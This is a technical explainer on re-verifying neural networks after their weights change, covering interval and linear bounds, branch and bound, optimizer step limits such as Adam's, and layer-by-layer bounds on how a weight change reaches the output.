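# Re-verifying a neural network after its weights change

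## What a weight update does to a proof about a neural network

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to show that a network behaves as required on every input in a given range. Testing cannot show this because it covers only the inputs somebody tried, and even a small photograph has more slight variants than anyone could run through a classifier. A verifier, the program that does the proving, covers the whole range at once. Engineers want such proofs where one bad output could do great damage, such as in collision-avoidance advice for aircraft or power grid control.

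A proof about a neural network applies only to the weights the verifier used in its calculation. If a weight changes, the proof no longer covers the network in use. The new network may still meet the requirement, and often will if the change was small, but the old proof does not establish this. This is not a problem for networks that are verified once and then frozen. But many networks keep changing, some of them while they are running, and a new proof can take longer than the time between two changes.

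### What a verifier has to prove

Most of the theory concerns feedforward networks with ReLU activations. Such a network passes a vector of numbers through a series of layers. Layer i takes the vector zᵢ₋₁ from the layer before it, multiplies it by a weight matrix Wᵢ, adds a bias vector bᵢ and applies the function ReLU(a) = max(0, a) to each entry:

zᵢ = ReLU(Wᵢ zᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

The input x is z₀, and the last layer normally omits the ReLU so that outputs can be negative. Each entry of a layer is a neuron, and the input to its ReLU is its pre-activation. The ReLU turns a negative pre-activation into zero (the neuron is off) and leaves a positive one unchanged (the neuron is on). For any fixed pattern of on and off neurons, the network is a linear function, which is easy to bound. But a network with 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, too many to check one by one.

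The requirement to be proved is called the specification. It consists of a set X of inputs and a set Y of permitted outputs, and it holds if the network's output f(x) lies in Y for every x in X. Wei and Liu (2021), in *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates*, write this as f(X) ⊆ Y. The most widely studied specification is local robustness, which requires that a classifier's label for a correctly labeled image stay the same when every pixel can vary by up to some small amount ε.

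The reachable set f(X) is the set of all values the output can take for inputs in X. Computing it exactly is rarely practical, so verifiers compute an enclosure, a simpler set that is guaranteed to contain it. If the enclosure lies inside Y, so does the reachable set, which completes the proof. If part of the enclosure lies outside Y, the result is inconclusive, because the values outside Y may be real outputs or may belong to the over-approximation, the part of the enclosure that the network can never reach.

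A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always proves the property or finds a counterexample, meaning an input in X whose output falls outside Y. A method that only computes a true enclosure is sound but incomplete, because it returns either "proved" or "unknown". Complete verification takes more computation. Deciding robustness for ReLU networks is NP-complete, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin note in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), so every known complete method takes exponential time in the worst case.

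### Bounding an output with intervals

The cheapest enclosure comes from interval arithmetic. The verifier keeps a lower bound l and an upper bound u for each neuron and pushes them forward a layer at a time. For a linear step Wz + b, it separates the weight matrix into its positive entries W⁺ and its negative entries W⁻. A positive weight carries an upper bound to an upper bound, while a negative weight swaps the two ends:

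new l = W⁺l + W⁻u + b  
new u = W⁺u + W⁻l + b

A ReLU then replaces any negative bound with zero.

Take a network with one input, two hidden neurons and one output:

f(x) = 2·ReLU(x + 1) + 2·ReLU(1 − x), for x in [−1, 1]

The specification is f(x) ≤ 7. Over this range, neither x + 1 nor 1 − x goes below zero, so both neurons are always on and f(x) = 2(x + 1) + 2(1 − x) = 4. The reachable set is therefore {4}, and the specification holds with a margin of 3.

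Interval arithmetic does not show this. For x between −1 and 1, the pre-activations x + 1 and 1 − x both lie in [0, 2], and the ReLUs leave those intervals unchanged. Doubling each interval and adding the results gives [0, 8] for the output. The upper bound exceeds 7, so the verifier has to return "unknown".

The slack arises because intervals give the range of each neuron but don't capture the fact that the neurons share an input. Reaching the value 8 would require x + 1 and 1 − x both to equal 2, so x would have to be 1 and −1 at once. The slack compounds in deep networks, since each layer starts from the inflated intervals of the one before. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured the effect in an experiment that spread a verifier over two graphics processors (GPUs). To reduce communication, they used plain interval bounds for some of the intermediate layers where the original used tighter ones.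 On digit classifiers from a public benchmark, the lower bound on the output moved by about 5.6 in a 256×4 network and by 792 in a 256×6 network. The bounds were still sound, but a bound that is off by hundreds is unlikely to prove anything.

### Splitting the problem

One remedy is to cut the input set into smaller pieces and bound the output on each separately. For the two-neuron network, we can split the inputs at x = 0. On [−1, 0], x + 1 lies in [0, 1] and 1 − x lies in [1, 2], so the output lies in [2, 6]. On [0, 1], the two ranges swap and the output again lies in [2, 6]. The two pieces cover every input and 6 is below 7, so this proves the property.

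Each piece of the input range is called a branch. For this network, the interval bound on a branch of width h is 4 + 2h, which gives 8 with no split, 6 with two branches and 5 with four. The margin is the distance between the proved bound and the limit in the specification. With two branches the margin is 7 − 6 = 1, although the true output is 3 below the limit. The proof guarantees only the proved margin, and proving a larger one requires more branches.

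Splitting the input set works well when the network has few inputs, as in a small controller. For images, which have thousands of inputs, verifiers usually split on neurons instead. A ReLU is stable over a set of inputs if its pre-activation never changes sign there, and unstable if the bounds on its pre-activation satisfy l < 0 < u. A stable ReLU is already linear over the set. For an unstable one, the verifier considers two cases, pre-activation at least zero and pre-activation below zero, and the ReLU is linear in each. The two cases cover every input in the set, so proving the property in both proves it for the whole set.

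Between splits, modern verifiers use linear relaxation, which gives tighter bounds than intervals. It keeps the bounds as linear functions of the input, which preserves dependencies between neurons. Stable ReLUs need no approximation. For an unstable ReLU with pre-activation a, the verifier uses the line u(a − l)/(u − l) as the upper bound and a line λa as the lower bound, where λ can be anything from 0 to 1. The two-neuron network has no unstable ReLUs, so linear relaxation gives exactly 4 without a split.

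That stability is fragile, because the lowest pre-activation of each neuron is exactly 0. Suppose a weight update lowers the first bias from 1 to 0.8. The pre-activation x + 0.8 now lies in [−0.2, 1.8], so the neuron has become unstable. The line 0.9(x + 1) bounds the neuron's output from above, so the network's output is at most 1.8(x + 1) + 2(1 − x) = 3.8 − 0.2x, which is never more than 4. Interval bounds without a split would give 7.6.

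Verifiers combine these pieces in a search called branch and bound. In the version that Ren, Zhang and colleagues describe in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026), the verifier first bounds the whole problem and computes a score, which is positive if the enclosure satisfies the specification. If the score is negative, a heuristic picks a ReLU, and the verifier splits the problem into that neuron's two cases and queues both to be bounded and scored in the same way. The proof is finished when the queue is empty. Splitting every one of R neurons would take 2ᴿ calls to the bounding method, so the size of the search depends heavily on the heuristic and on tightening the bounds after each split. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) notes that this tightening slows the growth of the search tree. In practice the trees stay far below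 the worst case, and Ren and colleagues report sizes between 163 and 2,535 nodes for five small image classifiers. Trees of that size still require hundreds or thousands of bound computations for one specification on one set of weights.

### Updates that void the proof

Suppose an update changes both output weights of the two-neuron network from 2 to some other positive value w. The output is now 2w everywhere, while the interval bound from the two old branches is 3w. The old split still proves the specification for w up to 7/3. Between 7/3 and 3.5, the specification is true but the old split no longer proves it, and a verifier needs more branches. It needs six equal branches at w = 3 and 34 at w = 3.4. Above 3.5, the specification is false. Someone who has only the original proof and doesn't know how far the weights moved cannot tell which of these cases applies.

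In practice, weight updates differ in how often they happen and how much of the network they change. Online adaptation is the most demanding kind. A deployed network receives new data, computes the gradient of its error and moves its weights a small step against that gradient. Wei and Liu's example is a network that predicts the paths of vehicles and adapts to individual drivers' habits. The network may take a step after every new observation, which can mean many steps a second. Meta-learning prepares a network for such adaptation by searching for starting weights from which a few gradient steps, called inner steps, are enough to learn a new task. A meta-learned robot takes these steps after deployment, on a task its designers may never have seen, and the steps are meant to change its behaviour noticeably.

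Fine-tuning is further training on new data, usually in a session with a beginning and an end. It may change all the layers, or only the last layer, the final linear map from features to outputs, with the other layers frozen. Compression also changes weights, though it is meant to preserve the network's behavior. Quantization rounds the weights to fewer bits, which changes every weight slightly. In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) put the rounding error at 0.2% of a layer's weight range for 8 bits and 0.05% for 10. Pruning changes some weights by their full magnitude, setting them to zero, and leaves the rest alone.

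For a complete verifier all of these are the same event. As Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues observed in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023), existing tools had to start from scratch however slight the modification, and developers fell back on test accuracy as their main measure of quality. They also point to a difference from ordinary software, where engineers have long reused proofs from one version of a program to the next. An edit to a program tends to be local. A gradient step usually changes weights in several layers at once, so there is no untouched remainder whose proof simply carries over. (Fine-tuning the last layer alone is the obvious exception.)

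How serious this is depends on how much time is available for re-verification. A company that quantizes a network once before release can run a verifier overnight, but there is no time for that when a controller adapts while it is steering something.

### Every future network, or only the next one

Without a limit on the updates, a single proof before deployment usually cannot cover every network they could produce, because some of those networks violate the specification. In the two-neuron network, for example, output weights above 3.5 violate it, and the rule for a gradient step does not keep them below 3.5.

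Some limit on how much the weights can change is therefore necessary, but a realistic one is hard to choose in advance because, as Wei and Liu point out, the rate of change depends on data that will arrive only during operation. If the requirements and inputs can drift as well, a proof made beforehand has to show that every future network maps every future input to outputs that meet all the future requirements. This may be far more than anyone needs, and it is often intractable to check. Even with a modest limit, verification is harder than before, because thousands or millions of weights now vary alongside the input, and each one widens the enclosure.

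One of the two more modest approaches that remain is to check each new network as it appears. The specification then covers only the current weights and inputs, which is a much smaller claim. But the check has to finish before anything acts on the network's output, and if it fails, Wei and Liu's scheme stops the process until somebody repairs the network. In their experiments, repeated splitting and bounding took up to 99.4% of the verification time, so most efforts to speed up such checks try to avoid that work, for example by keeping the branches of the earlier proof.

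The other approach is to prove a region of weights safe in advance and keep every update inside it. For the two-neuron network, a single calculation with the split at x = 0 shows that any pair of output weights no larger than 7/3 meets the specification, provided the hidden layer doesn't change. Checking an update then only requires comparing the two output weights with 7/3. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) favor this approach because, they argue, full re-validation after each update is often impractical: it can take too much computation or time, or the training data may no longer be available. *SafeAdapt* (2026) applies the approach to reinforcement learning, where earlier work had used verification as a check after the fact.

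A region of weights proved safe in advance restricts what the network can learn. A region containing only the present weights is valid but allows no learning, so larger regions are more useful. Finding the largest one exactly is intractable, according to Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, and loose bounds shrink the provable region further. *SafeAdapt* uses interval arithmetic, whose bounds loosen as networks get deeper, and names this as a limit on the size of its regions. Neither approach is always better, but if the verifier can keep up with the updates, checking each updated network restricts learning less, because the verifier can accept every update it proves safe and nobody has to guess where learning will lead.

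### What verifiers can handle in 2026

A verifier's ability to keep up with weight changes depends first on what it can verify at all. The best public measure of this is an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 tools and a main track of 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a specification and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch and bound on a GPU. It solved 3,164 instances (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which was built in two months with an AI coding agent, solved 3,108.

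| Benchmark | Networks | Parameters | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Aircraft collision avoidance, 5 inputs | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| VGG16 | Large convolutional image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| TinyImageNet | Residual image classifier | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 | Residual image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | Two or three layers, small images | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
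| Challenging certified training | Convolutional image classifiers | not given | 38 of 60 |

Parameter count is evidently a poor guide to difficulty. Some of the VGG16 specifications let only a single pixel vary, so that result is less impressive than it looks in the table. The vision transformers have about two thousand times fewer parameters but were much harder for the winner. Transformers contain operations, such as the softmax in their attention layers, that are harder to bound than a ReLU. The low score in the last row is also partly due to selection, because the benchmark's author deliberately included instances that α,β-CROWN had failed to solve in 1,000 seconds. About 5% of the 60,000 candidate problems had timed out.

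One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances, but that figure deserves some caution. The benchmark's designers had removed most instances with counterexamples, so a tool that wrongly answered "proved" would seldom be caught there. Even when a method is sound on paper, its implementation can give wrong results. On other benchmarks, ACT incurred ten penalties for incorrect results or missing counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 penalties of this kind, and the winner had one.

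Verifiers do not yet scale to whole language models, even small ones like GPT-2. That model, from 2019, has 124 million parameters, fewer than VGG16. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, wanted to bound how far simplified versions of parts of GPT-2 could depart from the original when synonyms replace words in a sentence. Because they could not verify the full model, they took each layer separately and built a new input set for it, instead of carrying one set through from the start. Such a set might not contain everything the earlier layers can produce. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) likewise certifies attention in single early layers of GPT-2, taking about a second per sample for the first layer.

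Memory is also a constraint. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that the weights of a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons take up about 4 gigabytes, before the verifier stores any bounds. Once branch and bound starts, the slopes λ that the verifier tunes for each neuron take up the most memory.

When a network keeps learning, the time each proof takes matters as much as the network's size. The ACAS Xu networks, with 300 neurons each, are among the easiest in the competition, but some of the proofs took days when researchers first verified them. In 2026, α,β-CROWN finished most of them in under three seconds, not counting several seconds of start-up. A controller of that size taking ten gradient steps a second would still update its weights about twenty times during a two-second proof, so the proof would apply to weights the controller no longer used.

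## Bounding how far each layer's weights move in one step

An earlier proof can help with an updated network only if somebody knows how far the weights have moved since. Wei and Liu measure this one layer at a time. For layer i, the layer-wise weight change between times t₁ and t₂ is

Δᵢ(t₁, t₂) = ‖Wᵢ(t₁) − Wᵢ(t₂)‖∞

where Wᵢ includes the biases as an extra column. The maximum one-step change, Δᵢ*, is the largest value of Δᵢ(t, t + 1) over all pairs of consecutive steps. Each layer gets its own number because layers do not move equally. In Wei and Liu's experiments, the front layers usually moved most.

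### Three measures of the same change

Wei and Liu do not define the norm ‖·‖∞, which for a matrix usually means the largest row sum. They seem to use it differently, because they widen every weight in a layer by a multiple of Δᵢ* to tolerate future updates, which makes sense if Δᵢ* is the largest change in any single weight.

Bounds on the output need something else, namely a limit on how much the change can stretch a vector. Let D be the difference between the old and new weight matrices of a layer with n inputs and m outputs, leaving the biases aside. If z is the vector entering the layer, the pre-activations change by Dz. The row-sum norm of D is the largest total of absolute values along any row, and multiplying it by the largest entry of z gives a limit on every entry of Dz. The spectral norm is the most by which D can multiply the ordinary length of a vector. If no single weight moved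 by more than δ, then

row-sum norm of D ≤ nδ  
spectral norm of D ≤ √(mn)·δ

D reaches both limits when every weight moves by δ in the same direction. In the two-neuron network, raising both output weights from 2 to 2.1 gives a largest single change of 0.1, a row sum of 0.2 and a spectral norm of about 0.14.

The gap grows with the width of the layer. Wei and Liu's motion-prediction network has 100 neurons in each hidden layer, and they measured a largest one-step weight change of about 0.0005. For a 100×100 layer, that figure implies only that the row-sum and spectral norms of the change are at most 0.05. If all the changes were that size but had random signs, the spectral norm would be around 0.01. Once an update exists, a program can avoid this loss of precision by subtracting the old weight matrix from the new one and summing the absolute values in each row, but the conversion is needed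 for updates that have not happened yet.

### Gradient descent and clipping

Plain gradient descent changes layer i by −αGᵢ, where α is the learning rate and Gᵢ is the gradient of the error with respect to that layer's weights. The change has size exactly α‖Gᵢ‖ in any norm, and the program can compute this before applying the update. Wei and Liu's learning rate was 0.001, so if they took plain gradient steps, their measured change of 0.0005 corresponds to a largest gradient entry of about 0.5.

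None of this limits the next step, because the next gradient depends on data that have not arrived. With squared error, the gradient at the output is twice the difference between the prediction and the target, so a target far enough from the prediction produces an arbitrarily large update. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) note in *Abstract Gradient Training* that a single arbitrary training example can have an unbounded effect on the gradient.

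Gradient clipping supplies the missing limit. Global clipping joins the gradients of all the layers into one long vector and, if its length exceeds a threshold c, shrinks it to length c. The squared length is the sum of the squares of all the entries, so no layer's part of the vector can be longer than c. After one step, every layer satisfies

‖Wᵢ(t + 1) − Wᵢ(t)‖_F ≤ αc

where ‖·‖_F, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Neither the spectral norm nor any single entry can exceed the Frobenius norm, so αc bounds them as well. The row sum is at most √n·αc. With α = 0.001 and c = 1, the spectral norm of the change is at most 0.001 in every layer, however wide. The layers also share this allowance. If one layer uses all of it, the others cannot move, so a proof that allows for a change of αc in every layer at once covers updates that can never happen.

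Sosnin and colleagues instead clip each entry of the gradient to the range from −κ to κ, which suits interval arithmetic better. No weight then moves by more than ακ in a step, but the bound on the whole matrix's change grows with the matrix's size.

These limits apply only if the optimizer updates the weights with the clipped gradient alone. Momentum weakens the limits because it adds a fading sum of past gradients to each step. If that sum keeps 90% of its size at each step, the total can reach ten times the clipping threshold.

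### The step bound for Adam

Adam, an optimizer used to train many networks, keeps two running averages for each weight: m, of the gradient, and v, of the squared gradient. It moves the weight by α·m̂/(√v̂ + ε), where α is the learning rate, the hats mark a correction for starting both averages at zero, and ε is a tiny constant. Multiplying all the gradients by the same positive number leaves m̂/√v̂ unchanged, so the learning rate largely sets the size of the step.

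Kingma and Ba (2014) describe the change Adam makes to each weight in one step as approximately bounded by the learning rate α. They give a larger limit of α(1 − β₁)/√(1 − β₂) for a weight whose gradient was zero at every earlier step, where β₁ and β₂ are the decay rates of Adam's running averages of the gradient and the squared gradient. At the default settings of β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, this limit is about 3.16α.

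But a weight can move by more than 3.16α in one step. Suppose it has zero gradient for 10,000 steps and then receives the same gradient g twice. After the second time, m is 0.19g and √v is about 0.0447g, so that step moves the weight by 4.25α. After twelve equal gradients, the step reaches 6.57α. This could plausibly happen in a deployed network. A ReLU that is off passes no gradient to its incoming weights, and unfamiliar data may switch it on after thousands of steps.

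A bound that holds for any sequence of gradients is

|change in one weight| ≤ α(1 − β₁) / (√(1 − β₂)·√(1 − β₁²/β₂))

which is 7.27α at the default settings. *Generalization error bounds for iterative learning algorithms with bounded updates* (2023) contains this formula, and Akrout and Tweed (2021), in *On a Conjecture Regarding the Adam Optimizer*, prove the inequalities behind it by induction, including the correction for starting at zero. Their proof needs β₂ ≥ 2β₁ − β₁², which the defaults satisfy. For other settings with β₁² < β₂, *DP-Muon* (2026) has a looser bound, which would be 72.7α at the defaults. Setting β₁ equal to β₂ brings the limit down to exactly α.

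Gradient clipping does not give Adam the limit αc. If clipping shrinks every gradient by the same factor, the factor cancels and the step is as large as before. *GradientStabilizer* (2025) describes a way to control the size of the gradients fed to Adam and derives a per-weight limit. That limit has √v̂ + ε in the denominator, so it is weak whenever v̂ is close to zero. AdamW, a common variant, also shrinks each weight w at every step, which adds αλ|w| to the bound. With a decay factor λ of 0.01 and a weight of 1, this adds only 0.01α.

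For a layer with n inputs and m outputs, the one-step limits are:

| Update rule | Any single weight | Row-sum norm | Spectral norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, each entry clipped at κ | ακ | nακ | √(mn)·ακ |
| Gradient descent, global clipping at c | αc | √n·αc | αc |
| Adam, default settings | 7.27α | 7.27nα | 7.27√(mn)·α |

In a 100×100 layer with α = 0.001, the Adam limit on the spectral norm is 0.727, while global clipping at c = 1 gives 0.001. The comparison is a little unfair because the two optimizers need different learning rates to learn equally fast. Still, a per-weight limit is a poor starting point for bounding a wide layer. An engineer who needs a smaller limit can cap each layer's final step after the optimizer computes it. This works with any optimizer, but it slows learning whenever the cap takes effect.

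In a low-rank update, the original matrix stays fixed and training changes two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it. If B changes by E and A changes by F, the layer's weights change by EA + BF + EF. The spectral norm of this change is at most ‖E‖‖A‖ + ‖B‖‖F‖ + ‖E‖‖F‖, so bounding it requires the current sizes of B and A as well as a limit on how far each moves in one step. Low rank does not guarantee a small change, since a matrix whose entries all equal δ has rank one and is the worst case for the conversions above.

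### Many steps

If a layer moves by at most s in one step, it moves by at most Ks in K steps, because the steps at worst all point in the same direction. In meta-learning, this bounds the whole adaptation, where K is the number of inner steps. For example, five inner steps with a learning rate of 0.01 and global clipping at 1 move each layer by at most 0.05 in the Frobenius norm. If the robot returns to its meta-learned weights before each new task, the same limit holds for every task.

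The step limit s has to hold at every inner step. Bounding the gradient at the starting weights is not enough, because the first step may switch a ReLU on and change the next gradient abruptly.

Online adaptation has no such reset. Each step starts where the last one ended, so even small steps can add up to a large drift over a day. Weight decay does put a permanent limit on the weights. *Implicit Bias of AdamW* (Xie and Li, 2024) shows that if the optimizer's own step never exceeds the learning rate, weights that start between −1/λ and 1/λ stay there, where λ is the weight decay coefficient. With λ = 0.01, the range is −100 to 100, which is far too wide for a useful proof.

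Wei and Liu therefore verify the network over a limited range of weights, and verify a new range when the weights leave it. Each weight may move from its value at the last verification by up to five times its layer's maximum one-step change, so the range lasts at least five steps. It lasts longer if the steps are smaller than the maximum or partly cancel, as they tend to when successive examples move the weights in different directions.

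Cancellation between steps can't be relied on to extend the tolerance much, because the tolerance ends as soon as one weight leaves its range. If 20,000 weights all moved by the full maximum at every step, each in a random direction, about 600 of them would move the same way six times in a row, so the tolerance would almost certainly end at the sixth step. For it to last longer, mostly the weights have to move by less than the maximum.

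### Measured and enforced maxima

Wei and Liu measured their figure of 0.0005 in one experiment, so it predicts future steps only if the data and training settings stay similar. A driver who suddenly behaves differently could cause larger prediction errors, and so larger steps than any recorded. Clipping or a cap on the step enforces a maximum even on new data.

The proof does not depend on this prediction, provided a program compares the actual weights with their permitted ranges after every update. Wei and Liu's algorithm makes this comparison, which takes one pass over the weights. If a step is larger than expected, the program detects it and a new proof has to begin earlier than scheduled. Wei and Liu also give a condition under which background processes can prepare each new range before the weights leave the old one. The condition assumes a fixed limit on every weight's step, which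 has to be enforced because later steps can exceed a measured maximum.

### Enclosing every outcome of training

Step limits hold for any training data, so they are loose when most of the data are known. Sosnin and colleagues developed a narrower alternative, Abstract Gradient Training, to study data poisoning, in which an attacker alters some of the training examples. It computes an interval for each weight that contains every value training could produce if up to n examples in each batch change.

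The calculation follows training step by step from the exact starting weights. At each step, interval arithmetic gives bounds on the network's outputs and then on each example's gradient that hold for every set of weights still possible. The method combines these into bounds L and U on the average gradient, assuming the worst n changes for each weight separately. A weight's interval [a, b] then becomes [a − αU, b − αL], where α is the learning rate.

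When an attacker can replace examples with anything, the method needs clipped gradients so that each replacement contributes at most κ in either direction. If one example in a batch of 100 is unknown, the interval for each weight after the first step is at most 0.04ακ wide, compared with 2ακ from the clipping limit alone. If all 100 are unknown, the method gives exactly the clipping limit. It therefore suits a planned fine-tuning session on mostly fixed data much better than online adaptation to arbitrary incoming data. The intervals are valid only for a fixed starting point, order of examples and training settings.

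The interval version usually adds less computation than one ordinary training run requires, but its bounds can be very loose. Each new interval is wider than the old one by α(U − L), so the intervals never shrink, even where real training would pull different starting weights together. Sosnin and colleagues compared it with an exact optimization method on a ten-parameter classifier trained on 128 points, one of which could have the wrong label. The interval method took 2.2 seconds and gave a total width of 339.7 across the ten parameters. The exact method reduced the total width to 15.3 but took 54 minutes, even though the classifier has far fewer parameters than the ACAS Xu networks.

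Large batches help because a few altered examples have less influence on the batch average. In a fine-tuning test on retinal scans, Sosnin and colleagues trained only the final dense layer, using batches of 6,000 images. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above the original model's until about 600 labels per batch were allowed to change.

Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, apply the same method to small classifiers that take their inputs from frozen language models. For 500 training examples and 100 steps, computing bounds for 100 different numbers of replaced examples took about two seconds. Smaller clipping thresholds tightened the bounds, while deeper networks and longer training loosened them, sometimes so much that they guaranteed nothing useful.

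## How a weight change reaches the output, and which layers matter most

When one layer's weights change, the values entering the next layer shift, and every later layer can enlarge or shrink that shift. A limit on each layer's weight change therefore does not by itself limit the change in the output. If the shift that reaches the output is no larger than the proved margin, the updated network still meets the specification and needs no new proof.

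### The layer-by-layer bound

Suppose we run the old and updated networks on the same input x and compare their values after each layer. Let zᵢ be the old network's values after layer i, and let eᵢ be the size of the difference between the two networks' values there. Since the input is the same, e₀ = 0.

Layer i can enlarge the difference in two ways. Its updated weights Wᵢ′ act on values that already differ by eᵢ₋₁. They also differ from the old weights by Dᵢ = Wᵢ′ − Wᵢ, and this difference acts on the old input zᵢ₋₁. A ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so

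eᵢ ≤ ‖Wᵢ′‖·eᵢ₋₁ + ‖Dᵢ‖·‖zᵢ₋₁‖

Applying this to each layer in turn, for a network with L layers, gives

‖f_new(x) − f_old(x)‖ ≤ Σᵢ ‖zᵢ₋₁‖ · ‖Dᵢ‖ · ‖Wᵢ₊₁′‖ ⋯ ‖W_L′‖

Each layer contributes one term, which is the size of its input times the size of its weight change times the product of the norms of all later layers. The matrix and vector norms have to match, so the spectral norm goes with a vector's Euclidean length, and the row-sum norm goes with a vector's largest entry in absolute value. In the weight change, a bias counts as a weight on an extra input that always equals 1. The norms of the later layers leave biases out because both sets of values being compared receive the same new bias, which cancels in their difference.

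The effect of a weight change depends on the size of the layer's input, because the weights multiply that input. Raising a weight by 0.1 shifts the pre-activation by 5 if the input is 50, and not at all if the input is zero. The earlier proof usually contains bounds on every layer's values over the whole input set X, so one calculation can cover every x in X. The product of norms limits how much the later layers can amplify the change. Three later layers with norm 2 can multiply it by up to 8, while three with norm 0.5 reduce it to an eighth or less. No layers follow the last one, so its term is the size of its input times the size of its weight change.

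The norms of the later layers have to come from the updated network. For example, suppose every weight and bias in the two-neuron network f(x) = 2·ReLU(x + 1) + 2·ReLU(1 − x) can move by up to 1, except the output bias, which stays at 0. The output can rise by 14. The formula gives a limit of 12 with the old norms, which is too low, and 16 with the updated norms. If the update hasn't happened yet, the old norm plus the limit on the weight change is a safe substitute.

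The bound holds even if the update switches some neurons on or off, because the argument does not depend on which neurons are on. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) uses a version for networks with one hidden layer that gives each weight its own coefficient. The output changes by at most the sum of the sizes of the weight changes, each multiplied by its coefficient. In the paper's construction, the coefficient for a hidden weight is 2, because inputs are at most 1 and output weights are at most 2. The coefficient for an output weight is the largest value its neuron can take, which is at most 2/3. This version needs no matrix norms, so it avoids the looseness that comes from converting limits on single weights into norms.

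### How far the two-neuron network can move

Splitting at x = 0 proved that the two-neuron network's output is at most 6, within the specified limit of 7. Now suppose that every weight and bias in the first layer can move by up to δ. On the branch [0, 1], the first neuron's pre-activation is at most (1 + δ) + (1 + δ) = 2 + 2δ. The second neuron's is at most 1 + δ, which it reaches at x = 0. The output is then at most 2(3 + 3δ) = 6 + 6δ, and by symmetry the other branch has the same bound, so the specification stays proved for δ up to 1/6.

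If only the two output weights change, the bounds on the hidden values still add up to 3. The output is then at most (2 + δ)·3 = 6 + 3δ, so the last layer tolerates changes of up to 1/3.

These two tolerances can't be used at the same time, because moving the first layer by 1/6 and the last by 1/3 raises the bound to about 8.17, above the limit of 7. If both layers can move by up to δ, the bound is (2 + δ)(3 + 3δ) = 6 + 9δ + 3δ², which stays at or below 7 only for δ up to about 0.107. The 3δ² term appears because the change in the output weights multiplies the change in the hidden layer.

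The general formula gives even smaller tolerances. For the first layer, the change has a row-sum norm of 2δ and the output weights have a row-sum norm of 4, so the output changes by at most 8δ. The old bound of 6 becomes 6 + 8δ, which reduces the tolerance for δ to 1/8.

| Weights that can move | Layer-by-layer bound | Intervals on the two branches | True limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 0.125 | 0.167 | 0.375 |
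| Last layer | 0.25 | 0.333 | 1.5 |
| Both | 0.081 | 0.107 | 0.271 |

The interval calculation does better than the formula because it accounts for where each neuron peaks. The second neuron has its highest bound at x = 0, where a change in its weight has no effect, but the formula still adds the full effect of that change.

Both methods give tolerances well below the true limits, mainly because they start from a proved bound of 6 when the real output is 4. With four equal branches, the interval bounds become 5 + 7δ for the first layer and 5 + 2.5δ for the last, so the tolerances rise to about 0.29 and 0.8. A verifier with spare time before the updates begin can therefore tighten the original proof, which allows larger weight changes in later updates.

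### Why the bound is looser in deep networks

A matrix's norm is the most it can amplify a change in any direction. A change passing through several layers is amplified by the full product of their norms only if each layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next layer stretches most, which is rare in practice. The formula also uses the worst input for each layer separately, though the worst input may differ between layers, and it counts every ReLU as passing on the whole change.

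A 100×100 layer whose weights are all 0.1 or −0.1, with random signs, roughly preserves the length of a typical vector. Its spectral norm is about 2. Interval arithmetic multiplies interval widths by the sum of the absolute weights in each row, which is 10. After three such layers, a typical change is about its original size, or smaller with ReLUs. The product of the spectral norms gives a bound of about 8 times the original size, and interval arithmetic gives a bound of 1,000 times.

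Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, compared a bound of this general kind with real changes in an image classifier. They pruned a ResNet18 network by increasing amounts and tracked its output on one image, where the correct class initially led the runner-up by 2.55. With 17% of the weights pruned, the lead had fallen by 5.38 and the label flipped. The bound on this fall was 72.87, more than 13 times the real one, and it ruled out a flip only up to 10% pruning. Even the 10% result was not quite proven, because they estimated the network's sensitivity from its gradient at the given weights, and the sensitivity could be higher at weights between the original and pruned ones.

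### Which layers matter

A layer can matter because updates change its weights a lot, because the output responds strongly to each unit of change in them, or because allowing them to vary loosens the computed bound. The layer that matters most can differ depending on which of these effects is measured, though people often conflate them.

Under plain gradient descent, the weights that affect the output most also take the largest steps, because the gradient for a weight is the error at the output times the output's derivative with respect to that weight. The effect of a small step is proportional to the same derivative, so each weight's contribution to the output change grows with the square of its derivative. In the two-neuron network at x = 0.5, the squared derivatives add up to 10 for the first layer and 2.5 for the last, so a small gradient step on that input changes the output four times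 as much through the first layer as through the last. Adam weakens the link between sensitivity and step size because it moves each weight by roughly the learning rate whether the gradient is large or small.

Wei and Liu used an interval network, a version of the network whose weights are ranges, and concluded that the front layers mostly determined its over-approximation. The weights in these layers also usually changed most in their experiments. Each range was a multiple of its layer's largest step, so the front layers usually had the widest ranges too. The result therefore can't separate the effect of being early in the network from the effect of larger weight changes.

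According to Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, a layer's position matters in itself. When they use interval arithmetic to find a region of safe weights, the ranges on the early layers contribute disproportionately to the bounds on the output. They expect the resulting regions to let weights in the later layers change more, and in a deep enough network the early layers may be effectively frozen. They take this from earlier work on Bayesian neural networks and do not measure it themselves.

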